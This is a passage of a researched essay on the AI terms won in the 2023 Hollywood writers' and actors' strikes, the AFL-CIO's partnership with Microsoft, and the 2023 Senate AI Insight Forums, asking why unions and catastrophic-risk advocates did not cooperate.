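The performers' union SAG-AFTRA made the accusation about AI copies of actors, though its own version mentioned only half a day's pay. The studios denied the accusation on 13 July 2023, the day the union called a strike. By then the Writers Guild of America (WGA) had been on strike for ten weeks. Both unions were bargaining with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents Disney, Netflix, Amazon, Apple and most of the other large studios and streaming services.

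### Demands and offers

The writers wanted three AI rules for any project under their contract. AI would not write or rewrite scripts, studios would not use its output as source material the way they use a novel, and nobody would train AI on the writers' scripts. According to WGA (2023), a side-by-side summary of demands, offers and the final deal, the AMPTP had rejected the proposal by 1 May and offered annual meetings about advances in technology instead. Most of the dispute was about pay and staffing. The guild valued its whole package at $429 million a year and the studios' offer at $86 million, so Lopez had reason to fear that negotiators would give up the AI rules in exchange for something bigger.

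The studios made concessions in August. Around the hundredth day of the strike, guild negotiators reported that the companies were at least "willing to talk" about AI, according to HeySoCal. On 11 August the studios made a new offer, which AMPTP (2023) later advertised as containing "unprecedented terms" on generative AI. They promised that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script, according to ABC News' *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios* (2023). The guild rejected the offer and, in a message to members on 24 August, called it "neither nothing, nor nearly enough" and estimated that the guild's demands would cost Disney 0.088% of annual revenue and Netflix 0.206% (WGA, 2023).

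SAG-AFTRA began its own talks on 7 June, after 98% of those voting had authorised a strike. The union wanted informed consent and fair pay whenever a studio used AI to substantially change a performance or made a digital replica, a computer-made copy of a performer's voice or likeness. Its negotiators claimed in *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023), a statement of 17 July, that the studios wanted to scan a background actor, pay for half a day's work and use the likeness "for any purpose forever". They also accused the studios of wanting to train AI on performances without consent or pay. Fortune (2023) reported that outraged actors shared the claims widely on social media.

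The studios disputed this. According to AMPTP's *Statement From Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding False Claim* (2023), their offer let a company use a background actor's replica only in the film for which it had hired the actor. Any other use would need the actor's consent and at least a minimum payment. Five days later AMPTP repeated this in more detail. The two accounts can't both be right about the same offer. Once the studios had said in public that reuse needed consent, they could hardly propose weaker terms. Their denial of 13 July did not mention training.

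### What the strikes cost

Writers could return to work on 27 September, after a 148-day strike (DLA Piper (2023) gives the terms). The actors' strike began on 14 July and lasted 118 days (Project Casting, *SAG-AFTRA Deal Summary*, 2023). At least one of the unions was on strike for 191 days, and both were on strike for 75 of those days.

The previous writers' strike, in 2007–08, lasted 100 days and cost the local economy an estimated $2–3 billion, according to HeySoCal. At the same daily rate, the 191 days of strikes in 2023 would have cost about $3.8–5.7 billion. This crude estimate is probably too low, because it isn't adjusted for inflation and an actors' strike also stops the filming of finished scripts.

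The guild valued its final deal at $233 million a year, $147 million more than the studios had offered in May. The increase closed about 43% of the gap between the two sides.

SAG-AFTRA reached its deal on 8 November. Members ratified it on 5 December by 78.33% on a turnout of 38.15% (SAG-AFTRA, 2023), so about 30% of eligible members voted yes. Some of the opposition concerned AI. The World Socialist Web Site (2023), which wanted members to reject the deal, argued that it would let studios replace many actors with digital replicas.

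### The writers' terms

Article 72, the AI section of the writers' contract, depends on the definition of a writer as a person. An AI system therefore cannot be a "writer", and its output cannot be "literary material", the contract's term for the scripts and outlines that earn writers pay and credit. The WGA (2023) memorandum of agreement gives examples of how this affects pay.

Under Article 72, a studio that starts with an AI draft saves nothing on the writers' minimum fees. Suppose a studio generates a screenplay with AI and hires a writer to rewrite it. A rewrite normally earns much less than a new screenplay, but the studio must pay her the full minimum for a screenplay, plus the extra sum due to someone who starts from nothing. The AI draft does not reduce her credit, and she keeps the "separated rights" given to writers of original screen material, such as the right to publish it as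 a book. If the studio then hires someone else to revise her version, that second writer gets only the rewrite rate, because her draft is literary material and the AI's was not.

The studio must also tell the writer that AI produced the material. These rules apply only to unpublished AI writing, so a studio could have put an AI-written story online and then hired someone to "adapt" it. The companies agreed not to publish AI writing for the purpose of evading the rules.

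A studio cannot make a writer use ChatGPT to write, but it can require other AI tools, such as plagiarism detectors. A writer may use AI with the studio's consent, and the result counts as the writer's own literary material. One writer told LAist that this provision was "us being open to the future", although "every writer I know loathes it".

The guild did not get the ban on AI writing it had asked for. Article 72 does not prohibit generating a script with AI or filming one that nobody has rewritten. In 2023 few people thought AI could write a script good enough to film unchanged, but the writers' protection depends on studios still needing someone to rewrite AI scripts.

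The guild also did not win its ban on training. Both sides reserved their rights, and the contract leaves writers, or the guild on their behalf, free to argue that training on their scripts is unlawful, so the studios cannot claim that the guild accepted training by signing. But studios own the copyright in most of the scripts they commission, so a writer's claim has to rest on whatever rights she has kept. The studios also agreed to meet the guild about AI at least twice a year if it asked, up from the annual meetings they had offered in May.

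### The actors' terms

The actors' contract treats three kinds of digital performer differently. An employment-based digital replica copies a performer whom the studio has hired for the film. An independently created digital replica is one the studio did not make, such as a copy the performer already owned. A synthetic performer looks like a real person but is not recognisable as any particular one, and no human supplies its voice.

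The 2023 contract required performers' consent for both employment-based and independently created replicas. Performers were owed residuals, the payments due when a film is shown again, on work by an employment-based replica as if they had done it in person, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*. For an independently created replica, the contract set no minimum fee and left the amount to negotiation. For a synthetic performer, the studio only had to notify the union and bargain over whether it owed anything. DLA Piper (2023) called this a key area that the deal did not address.

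The table shows how these terms apply to one case, in which a studio hires a woman as a background actor in a street scene and wants to keep using her likeness. The 2026 terms come from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| What the studio does | Under the 2023 contract | Under the 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Calls her in only for a scan | Pays her for a full day | Same, but it must have a business reason that it could state |
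| Gives her replica a principal role in the film | Pays her a principal's rate for the days she would have worked | Same |
| Reuses the replica in another film | Needs her consent again and must negotiate a fee | Same |
| Builds a replica from the film's own footage, without a scan | Contract not explicit | The same protections apply as after a scan |
| Uses the replica during a strike | No explicit ban | Not allowed if the use needs her consent and she could have refused the work |
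| Generates a minor character who resembles nobody | Notifies the union and bargains, but needs no consent from her | Also promises not to plan this unless the character adds "significant additional value" |

The contract therefore barred studios from reusing a scan forever without asking the actor, which the union had accused them of wanting to do. The protection is weaker within the original film. The principal's rate does not help a background actor whose replica stays in the crowd, and crowd scenes are the studios' most obvious use for replicas.

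The last row shows the most serious gap. Each protection for replicas makes them more expensive than a character who resembles nobody, so a studio that wants to avoid consent and residuals has a reason to generate such a character instead. The studio could even have trained the software on footage of the same background actors, and none of them could show that the new face was based on theirs.

Studios also did not need an actor's consent in two cases in 2023. They could digitally alter a performance if they stayed within what had been "scripted, performed and/or recorded", which left room to argue about which version of the script counted. They could also use a replica to dub an actor into another language.

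### What changed in 2026

Neither union struck when its contract came up for renewal. The writers ratified a new one in April 2026 with 90.38% in favor (WGA, 2026). The actors ratified theirs in June with 91.4% in favor (Screen Daily, 2026), though only about 19% of those eligible voted (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026).

The actors closed several of the gaps. Only the script an actor had received by the day of filming now counts as "scripted". Films that begin shooting from July 2027 will need consent for dubbing with a replica. The minimum fee for an independently created replica is now a performer's day rate. A studio that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the same obligations.

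The studios made promises about synthetic performers but did not accept a ban. They endorsed a principle "strongly favoring human performances", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* (2026). They also said they did not *intend* to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless doing so added significant value to the film compared with using a digital replica. The union can take violations to arbitration and seek more than a human actor would have earned, but an arbitrator will have to decide what counts as significant value and what a studio intended.

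The unions made little progress on AI training. The new writers' contract keeps the 2023 protections and requires companies to notify the guild when they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system, according to WGA (2026). The guild can then ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers. The actors won similar terms. Neither union won the right to refuse AI training on its members' work, which the writers had demanded on 1 May 2023. Both contracts run until 2030.

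The ban on using replicas during a strike protects the actors' main source of power, since a studio with good enough copies could otherwise finish a film while its cast was on strike. The ban does not cover synthetic performers, and if they become good enough to play leading roles, a strike will hurt the studios less.

### The strikes and the catastrophic-risk advocates

It is unclear whether any catastrophic-risk advocates joined a picket line, gave money or met guild officials during the strikes, and the bargaining papers are not enough to tell. The guild's summary of its deal credits the solidarity of members and "our union siblings" and names no outside group, but a contract summary is an unlikely place to thank one. Individuals could also have marched without any record of it. Remmelt Ellen approached the National Association of Voice Actors and the Authors Guild that same summer, but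 Ellen was raising money for lawsuits, and neither group was on strike.

The two sides wanted different things. None of the writers' three AI demands concerned safety tests, limits on computing power or a pause, and SAG-AFTRA's concerned only consent, pay and the protection of human work. Article 72 names ChatGPT, Llama, Midjourney and Dall-E as examples of generative AI. All four came out before the pause letter, so a halt to systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have left them in use. A studio can also scan a background actor without a large language model. A six-month pause starting on 22 March, the date of the letter, would have ended five days before the writers went back to work.

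The unions also expected their members to earn money from AI. Actors collect a fee and residuals when studios use their digital replicas, and writers may use AI with the studio's consent. A union has less reason to ask for a halt to a technology once it has negotiated payment for its use.

The writers' demand on training came closest to a restriction on AI development, but it would have slowed the laboratories very little. Even if the guild's contracts covered 200,000 scripts of 25,000 words each, a generous guess, they would total about 5 billion words. Four days after the actors walked out, Meta released Llama 2, which it had trained on 2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The scripts would have made up about 0.3% of those tokens.

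The unions were striking against the studios, while the pause letter was addressed to AI laboratories. OpenAI and DeepMind were not parties to either contract, so the unions could not have bound them even by winning every demand. The one notable overlap was Amazon, which was among the companies the writers had struck. On 25 September 2023, the date on the writers' agreement, it announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, one of the laboratories that the advocates feared. An advocate looking for common ground with the writers could have pointed to that investment.

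Catastrophic-risk advocates had other work during the strikes, but that is a poor explanation for their silence, because a letter of support takes little time. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement four weeks into the writers' strike, Bengio testified to the Senate while both unions were out, and the British government was preparing its summit. The advocates and the unions were not completely separate, since the Writers Guild took part in the Senate's AI discussions that autumn. The pause letter had also raised the loss of fulfilling jobs, which was an issue in the writers' strike.

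A gift of $1 million would have come to $87 for each striking writer. That could not have decided the strike, but the gesture would have mattered more than the money because unions tend to remember who supported them.

An endorsement from AI-risk advocates might also have embarrassed the writers, who were arguing that AI output was not real writing and that studios should not treat it as such. The advocates were warning that AI might soon outdo people at almost everything, and a studio negotiator could have quoted them as evidence that the software was ready to take over. The actors would have had less trouble with such an ally, since they had titled their own statement as a fight for the survival of their profession and used the phrase "replacement of human performances" in it.

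The unions and the catastrophic-risk advocates did not need each other for the contracts. The studios went from offering annual meetings to signing Article 72 because writers struck for 148 days. But the unions did need allies to deal with the companies that train AI on scripts and performances, because only legislators or courts could govern those companies and the unions could not win there by striking. SAG-AFTRA supported a California safety bill in 2024 and signed a joint declaration with the Future of Life Institute in 2026.

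## The unions' AI agenda and the AFL-CIO's partnership with Microsoft, 2023

Unions had few members in AI laboratories, so dealing with those companies fell largely to the AFL-CIO, a federation of 60 unions with 12.5 million members. SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Communications Workers of America (CWA) belonged to it, but the Teamsters and the Service Employees International Union did not. The federation lobbies and turns out voters, but it leaves strikes and most bargaining to its member unions.

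In 2019 a commission of union leaders recommended that the AFL-CIO set up an organisation to work on technology. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute opened in January 2021 (Campbell, *AFL-CIO Launches Tech Unit To Navigate Changing Workplace*, 2021). The federation calls it the labor movement's think tank. In August 2023 the institute advertised for a policy adviser at $85,000 to $95,000 a year. The advertisement, *Policy Advisor on Industrial and Tech Policy* (AFL-CIO Technology Institute, 2023), lists subsidies for chip factories, regional innovation and digital trade among the likely subjects and does not mention AI. The institute had worked on AI, however, by helping the White House brief unions on a federal inquiry into software that monitors and manages workers.

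### What unions asked for

Labor had no single AI programme in 2023, and its demands were scattered across speeches, statements and meetings. In late August, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler told reporters that unions were still working out what to ask of Congress (Kullgren 2023, *Unions Must Be at Forefront of AI Battle, AFL-CIO President Says*). When the AFL-CIO published AI principles in October 2025, it called them the labor movement's "first comprehensive" AI agenda.

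One of the best records of the unions' AI agenda is the White House (2023) account of a meeting on 3 July with eleven labor representatives, including officials from SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guild and the autoworkers' union. They said employers used AI to track how fast people worked, often inaccurately, and that this raised stress and worsened mental health. They also complained of lost jobs, unpredictable schedules and threats to performers' ownership of their voices. Some praised tools that eased the strain of repetitive work. The representatives wanted workers to help decide how employers use AI.

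Their main way of getting that was collective bargaining. Edward Smith, a former national union leader, gave the classic precedent in the Fortune article *Artificial intelligence is making the union movement's case* (Smith, 2023). By his account, shipping companies wanted to move cargo in standard containers, which needed far fewer dockworkers. Harry Bridges, who led the West Coast dockworkers, agreed on condition that his members got a "piece of the machine". They won job security, higher wages, a shorter week and a pension fund that let some retire early.

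Unions also wanted limits on monitoring and on automated management, in which software does a supervisor's job. Shuler gave the example of a hotel where housekeepers have to follow an algorithm that puts the expensive rooms first, which makes their shifts harder and less predictable. She also wanted companies to retrain people whose jobs changed.

Shuler's most ambitious demand was for workers to have a say in design. In a speech at Harvard on 1 December 2023, she urged companies to involve workers while "still researching and developing the technology" (Shuler, 2023). She said labor's mission on AI was much bigger than the workplace, and mentioned civil rights, relationships and home loans, but not extinction or loss of control.

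### The two sets of demands compared

The table compares these demands with the Future of Life Institute's seven recommendations, as Stein-Perlman lists them, and with *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an October 2023 paper by Bengio, Hinton and other leading AI scientists. They asked governments to make developers register their models, report incidents and admit auditors, and called for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

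| Subject | Unions | Catastrophic-risk advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over new technology | Main demand | None |
| Monitoring and automated management | Limits on both | None |
| Retraining | A duty of employers, with government help | None |
| Influence over design | Workers, from the research stage | Independent experts and auditors |
| Laws instead of voluntary promises | Yes | Yes |
| Fake and copied content | Protection against disinformation and for performers' voices and likenesses | Standards for identifying AI-generated content |
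| Testing | Safeguards, without detail on tests | Outside audits |
| Liability | No specific demand found | Developers pay for harm |
| Whistleblowers | No specific demand found | Legal protection |
| Computing power | Public money for US chip factories | Control over who can use it |

The two sides agreed most clearly that voluntary promises were not enough. When the White House announced the AI companies' commitments in July 2023, the AFL-CIO called them "only a first step" and asked for laws that put workers and consumers at the center. The first commitment was to test AI systems before releasing them. A law requiring these tests would have given the federation the binding rule it wanted and catastrophic-risk advocates the tests they wanted, though the groups would still have had to agree on what to test for.

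Liability could have appealed to unions more than their statements suggest. US workers hurt on the job usually cannot sue their employer, because workers' compensation pays them a fixed benefit instead, but they can often sue the maker of a faulty machine. A rule that made AI developers liable for harm might have given an injured housekeeper a claim against the company whose software set her pace. The Future of Life Institute was thinking of much larger accidents, but the same rule could have covered both.

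One case shows why unions might have backed whistleblower protection. Ed Stackhouse, a member of a CWA union for Google workers, rated the answers of Google's chatbot, Bard, for a contractor. In May 2023 he warned Congress that raters had too little time to check the answers, which could make the product dangerous. A few weeks later the contractor dismissed him and several colleagues, and they called it retaliation. Advocates who feared that laboratories would hide safety problems had an interest in protecting workers like him. The CWA reported that Shuler took his account to a Senate forum that autumn, but no catastrophic-risk organisation is known to have taken up the case.

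The sharpest conflict was over retraining, because the advocates' forecasts undercut the case for it. If AI was about to outdo people at almost everything, a two-year apprenticeship offered little security. The same forecast threatened the kind of bargain Bridges had made. He could ask for a share of the gains from machines because shipping companies still needed dockworkers to run the ports, and a company that needs no workers has no reason to share anything with them. Someone who believed the forecast could have told unions to bargain for limits while employers still needed their members. That argument appealed to unions' own interests and did not depend on AI killing anyone. There is no sign that a catastrophic-risk organisation made it to a union in 2023.

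### The agreement with Microsoft

On 11 December 2023 the AFL-CIO and Microsoft announced what they called the first partnership between a labor organisation and a technology company to focus on AI. Microsoft (2023) gives three aims in the joint press release:

- Microsoft's experts would teach union leaders and workers about AI, first in sessions that winter and then in workshops for particular occupations through 2026.
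- Workers would give their views directly to Microsoft's developers, beginning with summits that the company would host.
- The partners would lobby together for training, including more apprenticeships and more money for technical education.

The partners also agreed on a neutrality framework, under which Microsoft would not fight its employees' attempts to form a union. American employers usually do fight, often with hired consultants and compulsory meetings, so neutrality makes organising much easier. The abstract of Davalos and Eidelson's Bloomberg report, *Microsoft and Labor Unions Form 'Historic' Alliance on AI*, describes the terms as a template, which leaves individual unions to make use of it. According to Milne's summary of a *New York Times* report, the framework covered about 100,000 US workers. Even if one in ten of them had joined a union, the AFL-CIO would have grown by less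 than 0.1%.

The model was a June 2022 agreement between Microsoft and the CWA, made while regulators were reviewing Microsoft's planned purchase of the video game company Activision Blizzard. Microsoft promised to stay neutral if Activision workers tried to unionize. The CWA, which had raised objections to the purchase, then told the Federal Trade Commission that it supported the deal. Labor could not strike against Microsoft's AI business, but it could offer the company political support in exchange for concessions.

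When the partnership was announced in 2023, the CWA had just reached a tentative agreement on AI for 376 workers at ZeniMax, a games company that Microsoft owns. *Early victory on the AI front*, in People's World, reports that the company accepted six principles for its use of AI. ZeniMax also had to tell the union when AI might affect members' work and bargain over the effects if the union asked. These commitments were much firmer than anything in the AFL-CIO's partnership with Microsoft.

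### Praise and objections

Matthew Loeb, whose union represents 168,000 stage and film crew, told People's World that the partnership was an "encouraging avenue" for unions and technology leaders. His union was about to negotiate with the studios over AI. Ben Speight, an organiser at the Animation Guild, hoped Microsoft's neutrality would bring in more members, since the company was becoming a producer of entertainment. Shuler stressed that Microsoft had put its promise in writing.

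Philip Freeman, a trainee at the European Trade Union Institute, welcomed the agreement as a step forward in Social Europe's *AFL-CIO/Microsoft AI partnership*, but noted that the partners had not published its terms and that it did not appear to be a binding contract. If Microsoft gave unions poor information or ignored their advice, the federation might have no remedy. Freeman also doubted whether the partnership covered OpenAI, whose models Microsoft sold. This was a serious gap because the press release promised workers a hearing with Microsoft's developers, but OpenAI's staff, who had built GPT-4, had made no such promise.

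ITPro's headline, *Microsoft seeks to ward off potential union action over AI job risks*, offered a more cynical reading. Microsoft did have that motive. In October, Betsy Masiello had written in Tech Policy Press that a resurgent labor movement might "come for AI", and advised AI companies to deal with labor policy early. Microsoft did so ten weeks later. Romsey (2024) reports in *Microsoft and AFL-CIO Partner on Developing AI* that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would not promise that no jobs would be lost to AI. No objection from the leader of a major American union has turned up.

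The press release shows how differently the partners saw AI. It cites an AFL-CIO poll in which 70% of workers worried about AI replacing them and a Microsoft study in which 70% would hand as much work as possible to AI. Both results could be true, since people may want AI to do their tedious tasks without losing their pay, but the release does not address who would decide which tasks AI takes over.

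### Why the federation accepted

The simplest explanation for the partnership is that Microsoft was one of the few companies willing to work with labor. Ten days before the announcement, Shuler complained at Harvard that companies that listened to workers were "few and far between". When the first summit took place at Microsoft's headquarters in 2024, she told GeekWire that labor's invitation to work together "doesn't often get accepted".

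The federation also had few other ways to influence AI. Congress had not passed labor's own bill to make organising easier, and AI legislation looked no closer to passing. The federation gave up little by entering the partnership, which did not commit unions to support Microsoft's AI products. But it risked becoming slower to call for rules that Microsoft disliked if it relied on the company for information and lobbied beside it for training money.

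The partnership does not seem to have softened the AFL-CIO's criticism of AI in the long run. In April 2026, Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026) still counted the federation among the company's partners. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reported that Shuler called the race to advance AI "reckless and dangerous" that same month. But this was more than two years after the partnership began, and the federation may have been gentler in the meantime because of it.

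### What each side could have offered

Catastrophic-risk advocates had no employees to unionise and no products for workers to help design, so they could not have matched Microsoft's terms. But they could have offered advice from people who did not sell AI. Freeman thought European unions should build their own technical expertise because they could not count on a company to supply it, and American unions had the same need.

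That expertise would have been cheap. At the salary the Technology Institute was advertising, plus 50% for other costs, $1 million a year would have paid for about seven advisers. Advocates could also have supplied expert witnesses willing to tell Congress that a model should not be released, which no Microsoft employee was likely to do.

The advocates were an imperfect fit for the unions, though. Most AI safety researchers studied how a powerful model might deceive its makers or escape control, but a hotel union needed someone who understood scheduling software, and AI ethics researchers were better qualified for that. Jaan Tallinn's investment in Anthropic also left the advocates' independence open to question, and a union that took their money would have faced the same questions about Musk and longtermism that the pause letter raised.

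Unions could have helped advocates learn whether laboratories were cutting corners, which no company would do. The CWA set up a committee on AI in August 2023 that included members who worked on AI systems at Google and its sister companies. People in such jobs could see these problems, and their union gave them some support if they spoke up. Unlike the advocates, unions also had members in most congressional districts.

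### Contact between them

No record has turned up of the AFL-CIO or any of its large member unions approaching a catastrophic-risk organisation in 2023, or of such an organisation approaching them. The closest known case is Ellen's conversations with creators' groups that summer about paying for lawsuits. Private meetings may well have taken place, and some of these people attended the same Senate forums that autumn.

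The federation was open to other kinds of allies. Its Technology Institute signed an undated letter asking Senate leaders to include worker protections, civil rights and measures against election misinformation in their AI legislation. Public Citizen, a consumer group, published the letter and signed it along with the Center for American Progress, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and Public Knowledge. None of the five signatories worked mainly on catastrophic risk.

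In September 2023 the Trades Union Congress, Britain's main union federation, formed a taskforce with lawyers, academics and technology specialists to draft a law on AI at work. No catastrophic-risk organisation is known to have joined it or offered to help, although the British government was then preparing a summit on the dangers such organisations had warned about that year.

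## The Senate forums and the Bletchley summit, September to December 2023

On 13 September 2023, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler attended a closed Senate meeting with Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Microsoft's president and about twenty other guests, three months before the AFL-CIO announced its partnership with Microsoft. It was the first of nine "AI Insight Forums" that Senator Chuck Schumer held to speed up AI legislation. Unions, Hollywood, civil-rights groups, AI ethics researchers and catastrophic-risk advocates each attended at least one. The forums therefore give some idea of what happened when someone else brought these groups together.

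### How the forums worked

Schumer hosted the forums with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four published a policy roadmap in May 2024 as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. In it they say they wanted developers, hardware suppliers, academics, unions and civil-rights leaders at every forum, because these groups were "too often siloed from one another". They moderated the discussions, and more than 150 experts took part.

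The press could not attend the forums. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, pieced together the discussions from guests' accounts and written statements. More than 65 senators came to the first forum, but the rules barred them from asking questions. Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". Later forums were shorter, and the fourth gave sixteen guests two hours in total, less than eight minutes each.

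Before the first forum, Lazzaro (2023), in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I*, complained that the Senate was limiting who took part in the conversation. Industry did have the largest share of guests, 44 of the 108 at the first six forums by Miller's count. But the forums were more varied than the public hearings on AI that a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. According to Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, participants in those hearings overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

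### What labor and civil-rights leaders said at the first forum

Schumer had promised a week beforehand that business, civil rights, defense, research, labor and the arts would be "all together, in one room", according to *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate’s First AI Insight Forum*. The unions sent Shuler, Meredith Stiehm of the Writers Guild and Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers. Maya Wiley came from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Janet Murguía from the Latino civil-rights organisation UnidosUS. Deborah Raji and Rumman Chowdhury, who research AI's present harms, also attended. So did the head of the Motion Picture Association, the big studios' trade body, while Stiehm's members were on strike against those studios.

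Nobody from the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety or MIRI attended this meeting. The closest to them were Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, which criticized social media companies. Both had signed the pause letter. The best-known warning came from Musk, whose car company was fighting unions. Ryan-Mosley, who interviewed Raji for *MIT Technology Review*, noted that early news coverage dwelt on Musk's talk of "civilizational risks". Union leaders at the meeting would have heard about catastrophe mainly from him.

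Stiehm introduced herself as "the lone artist at the table". In remarks reprinted in WGA's *IATSE Appreciation, a Power Trip, and Talking AI in DC* (2023), she set out three principles for any law on AI: consent, compensation and the protection of human jobs. She said the writers could win some of this from the studios, but most artists had no union to bargain for them and needed laws. The word "existential" was common on the picket line, she said, where it referred to writers' careers. She also said AI "cannot really create" and can only copy what people have made.

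Shuler later told a Harvard audience that she had asked the executives to involve workers from the research stage. She also raised the case of Ed Stackhouse, who rated Google's chatbot and had complained to Congress in May. According to the CWA, he stood beside her at the Capitol afterwards to answer reporters' questions.

Weingarten came closer to the advocates' language. In a statement that day from her union, the AFT, she said AI presented "serious concerns for democracy and humankind" and compared the rules it needed to the safety protections that had helped airlines grow. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute made the same comparison to senators six weeks later, though neither is known to have borrowed it from the other.

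Wiley's main worry was discrimination. In July she had met Vice President Harris and asked for companies to be made accountable for "preventing problems before they start", according to Skadden Fellowships' *Maya Wiley Urges Vice President Harris to Protect against Discriminatory AI* (2023). Her organisation, the Leadership Conference, asked a Commerce Department agency for risk assessments, civil-rights audits and a ban on discrimination by AI systems. Other civil-rights groups wanted similar things. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law told Miller that companies should test AI tools before and after release, much as builders have to assess environmental effects. Hewitt cited two activists who had made 85,000 robocalls in 2020, mostly to Black voters, to discourage voting by mail. Hewitt said that with AI they could have cloned the voice of someone those voters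 trusted.

Best of AI's *An inside look at Congress’s first AI regulation forum* (2023), a summary of an interview with Raji, reports that she thought the meeting was more of a rally than a serious policy discussion. She also thought the chief executives exaggerated what AI could do, and she wanted more people in the room who did not represent companies.

In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, Schumer told reporters that every guest raised a hand when he asked whether government should help regulate AI. That was the only point on which all these groups agreed in person, and it was broad enough for Altman and Mark Zuckerberg to accept too.

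### Guests sorted by topic

Schumer's office had settled on a list of topics in June that separated copyright, the workforce and "doomsday scenarios". After the first forum, guests mostly attended the session on their own subject. The table is based on the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's list of participants.

| Forum | Unions | Civil-rights groups and researchers on present harms | Catastrophic-risk advocates |
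|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September, opening | AFL-CIO, Writers Guild, American Federation of Teachers | Leadership Conference, UnidosUS, Raji, Chowdhury | None from the main organisations |
| 24 October, innovation | AFL-CIO Technology Institute | NAACP, Alondra Nelson, Suresh Venkatasubramanian | Tegmark |
| 1 November, workforce | Communications, electrical, nursing, hotel and food workers | None | None |
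| 1 November, high-impact uses | Service Employees | Urban League, National Fair Housing Alliance, Margaret Mitchell | None |
| 8 November, elections | None | Lawyers' Committee, National Coalition on Black Civic Participation | None |
| 8 November, privacy and liability | Retail workers | Color of Change, AI for the People | Legal Priorities Project |
| 29 November, copyright | SAG-AFTRA, stage and film crew, NewsGuild | Nicol Turner Lee | None |
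| 6 December, risk and "doomsday scenarios" | AFL-CIO Technology Institute | Data & Society, Renée Cummings | Bengio, Stuart Russell, Malo Bourgon of MIRI |
| 6 December, national security | Professional and technical engineers | American Civil Liberties Union, Brennan Center | None |

Unions filled 16 seats across the nine Senate forums. Catastrophic-risk advocates filled five, if the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group with roots in effective altruism, counts. Unions and catastrophic-risk advocates were both present at three of the forums.

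Hollywood and the catastrophic-risk advocates did not connect. At the copyright forum, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA asked for a federal right in one's own voice and likeness, and endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a draft bill against unauthorised digital replicas. The studios' association said it could not yet support the bill because of free speech concerns. Stability AI took part, but none of the artists suing it did. Justine Bateman, a writer and director, had already complained that Stiehm was the only artist among the first 43 guests.

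Two requests made eight days apart best show what was lost by sorting the groups into separate forums. On 24 October Tegmark wrote that developers should have to prove their most powerful systems safe before releasing them. On 1 November Bonnie Castillo, the head of National Nurses United, asked Congress to make employers prove that AI tools are safe and fair, complaining that hospitals used algorithms prone to errors and racial bias to override nurses' judgment. Both wanted to put the burden of proof on companies, and Tegmark's proposal also covered narrower systems in critical infrastructure, which in US policy includes health care. A single bill could have applied this requirement to both a hospital's diagnostic software and the next GPT. Tegmark and Castillo attended different forums, and there is no sign that they ever discussed such a bill.

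Liability offered a second chance to cooperate. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Tegmark wanted Congress to state that it does not protect AI companies from lawsuits over what their systems produce. At the privacy and liability forum, Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project also asked Congress to clarify whether the protection applies, and according to Miller many of the guests thought it should not. Public Knowledge, which had signed a letter to Senate leaders with the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute, agreed that it should not. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal already had a bill on the issue. This was one of the few times in 2023 that catastrophic-risk advocates and an ally of organised labor supported the same specific legal change, though no joint letter for it has turned up.

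### Tegmark's and Bourgon's statements

*Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) divides AI into narrow systems, general systems that people can control, and uncontrollable superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Tegmark argued that the first two could deliver nearly all of AI's benefits, and that the government should refuse to license superintelligence until it was certain it could control such systems. His other requests, such as outside audits and a federal AI authority, largely repeated the institute's April recommendations.

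Many civil-rights groups would have welcomed the audits and licenses, but Tegmark disagreed with them about narrow AI. He wrote that existing rules might often be sufficient, or need only minor changes, for narrow systems in fields such as finance, health care and employment. Those were the systems that the Leadership Conference and the unions most wanted to regulate. They included software that screens job applicants or sets a housekeeper's pace, which a licensing system focused on general-purpose models would mostly not have covered.

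*Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) is much bleaker. Bourgon expected human extinction to be the most likely result if anyone built smarter-than-human AI before researchers learned to make it want what people want. Bourgon proposed a federal office to license the most advanced AI work and authority for the government's new AI Safety Institute to stop development that threatened national security. Bourgon also proposed a registry of advanced AI chips and an alliance of countries that would commit not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe.

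Of the two, only Bourgon mentioned an artist. His wife sold digital design materials, and he said it looked "more and more like her business may crash" because of image generators. He offered this as evidence that AI was already affecting ordinary Americans, then moved on to systems that could outdo people at science and persuasion. None of the recommendations would have helped her. Restricting advanced chips might slow the next image generator, but it would not get her paid for work companies had already used.

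Bourgon's forecast also contradicted Stiehm's claim that AI can only copy. But Stiehm didn't need that claim to argue for consent and payment, because artists whose work helped train an AI have no less reason to demand payment if the AI is brilliant.

### The "doomsday" forum

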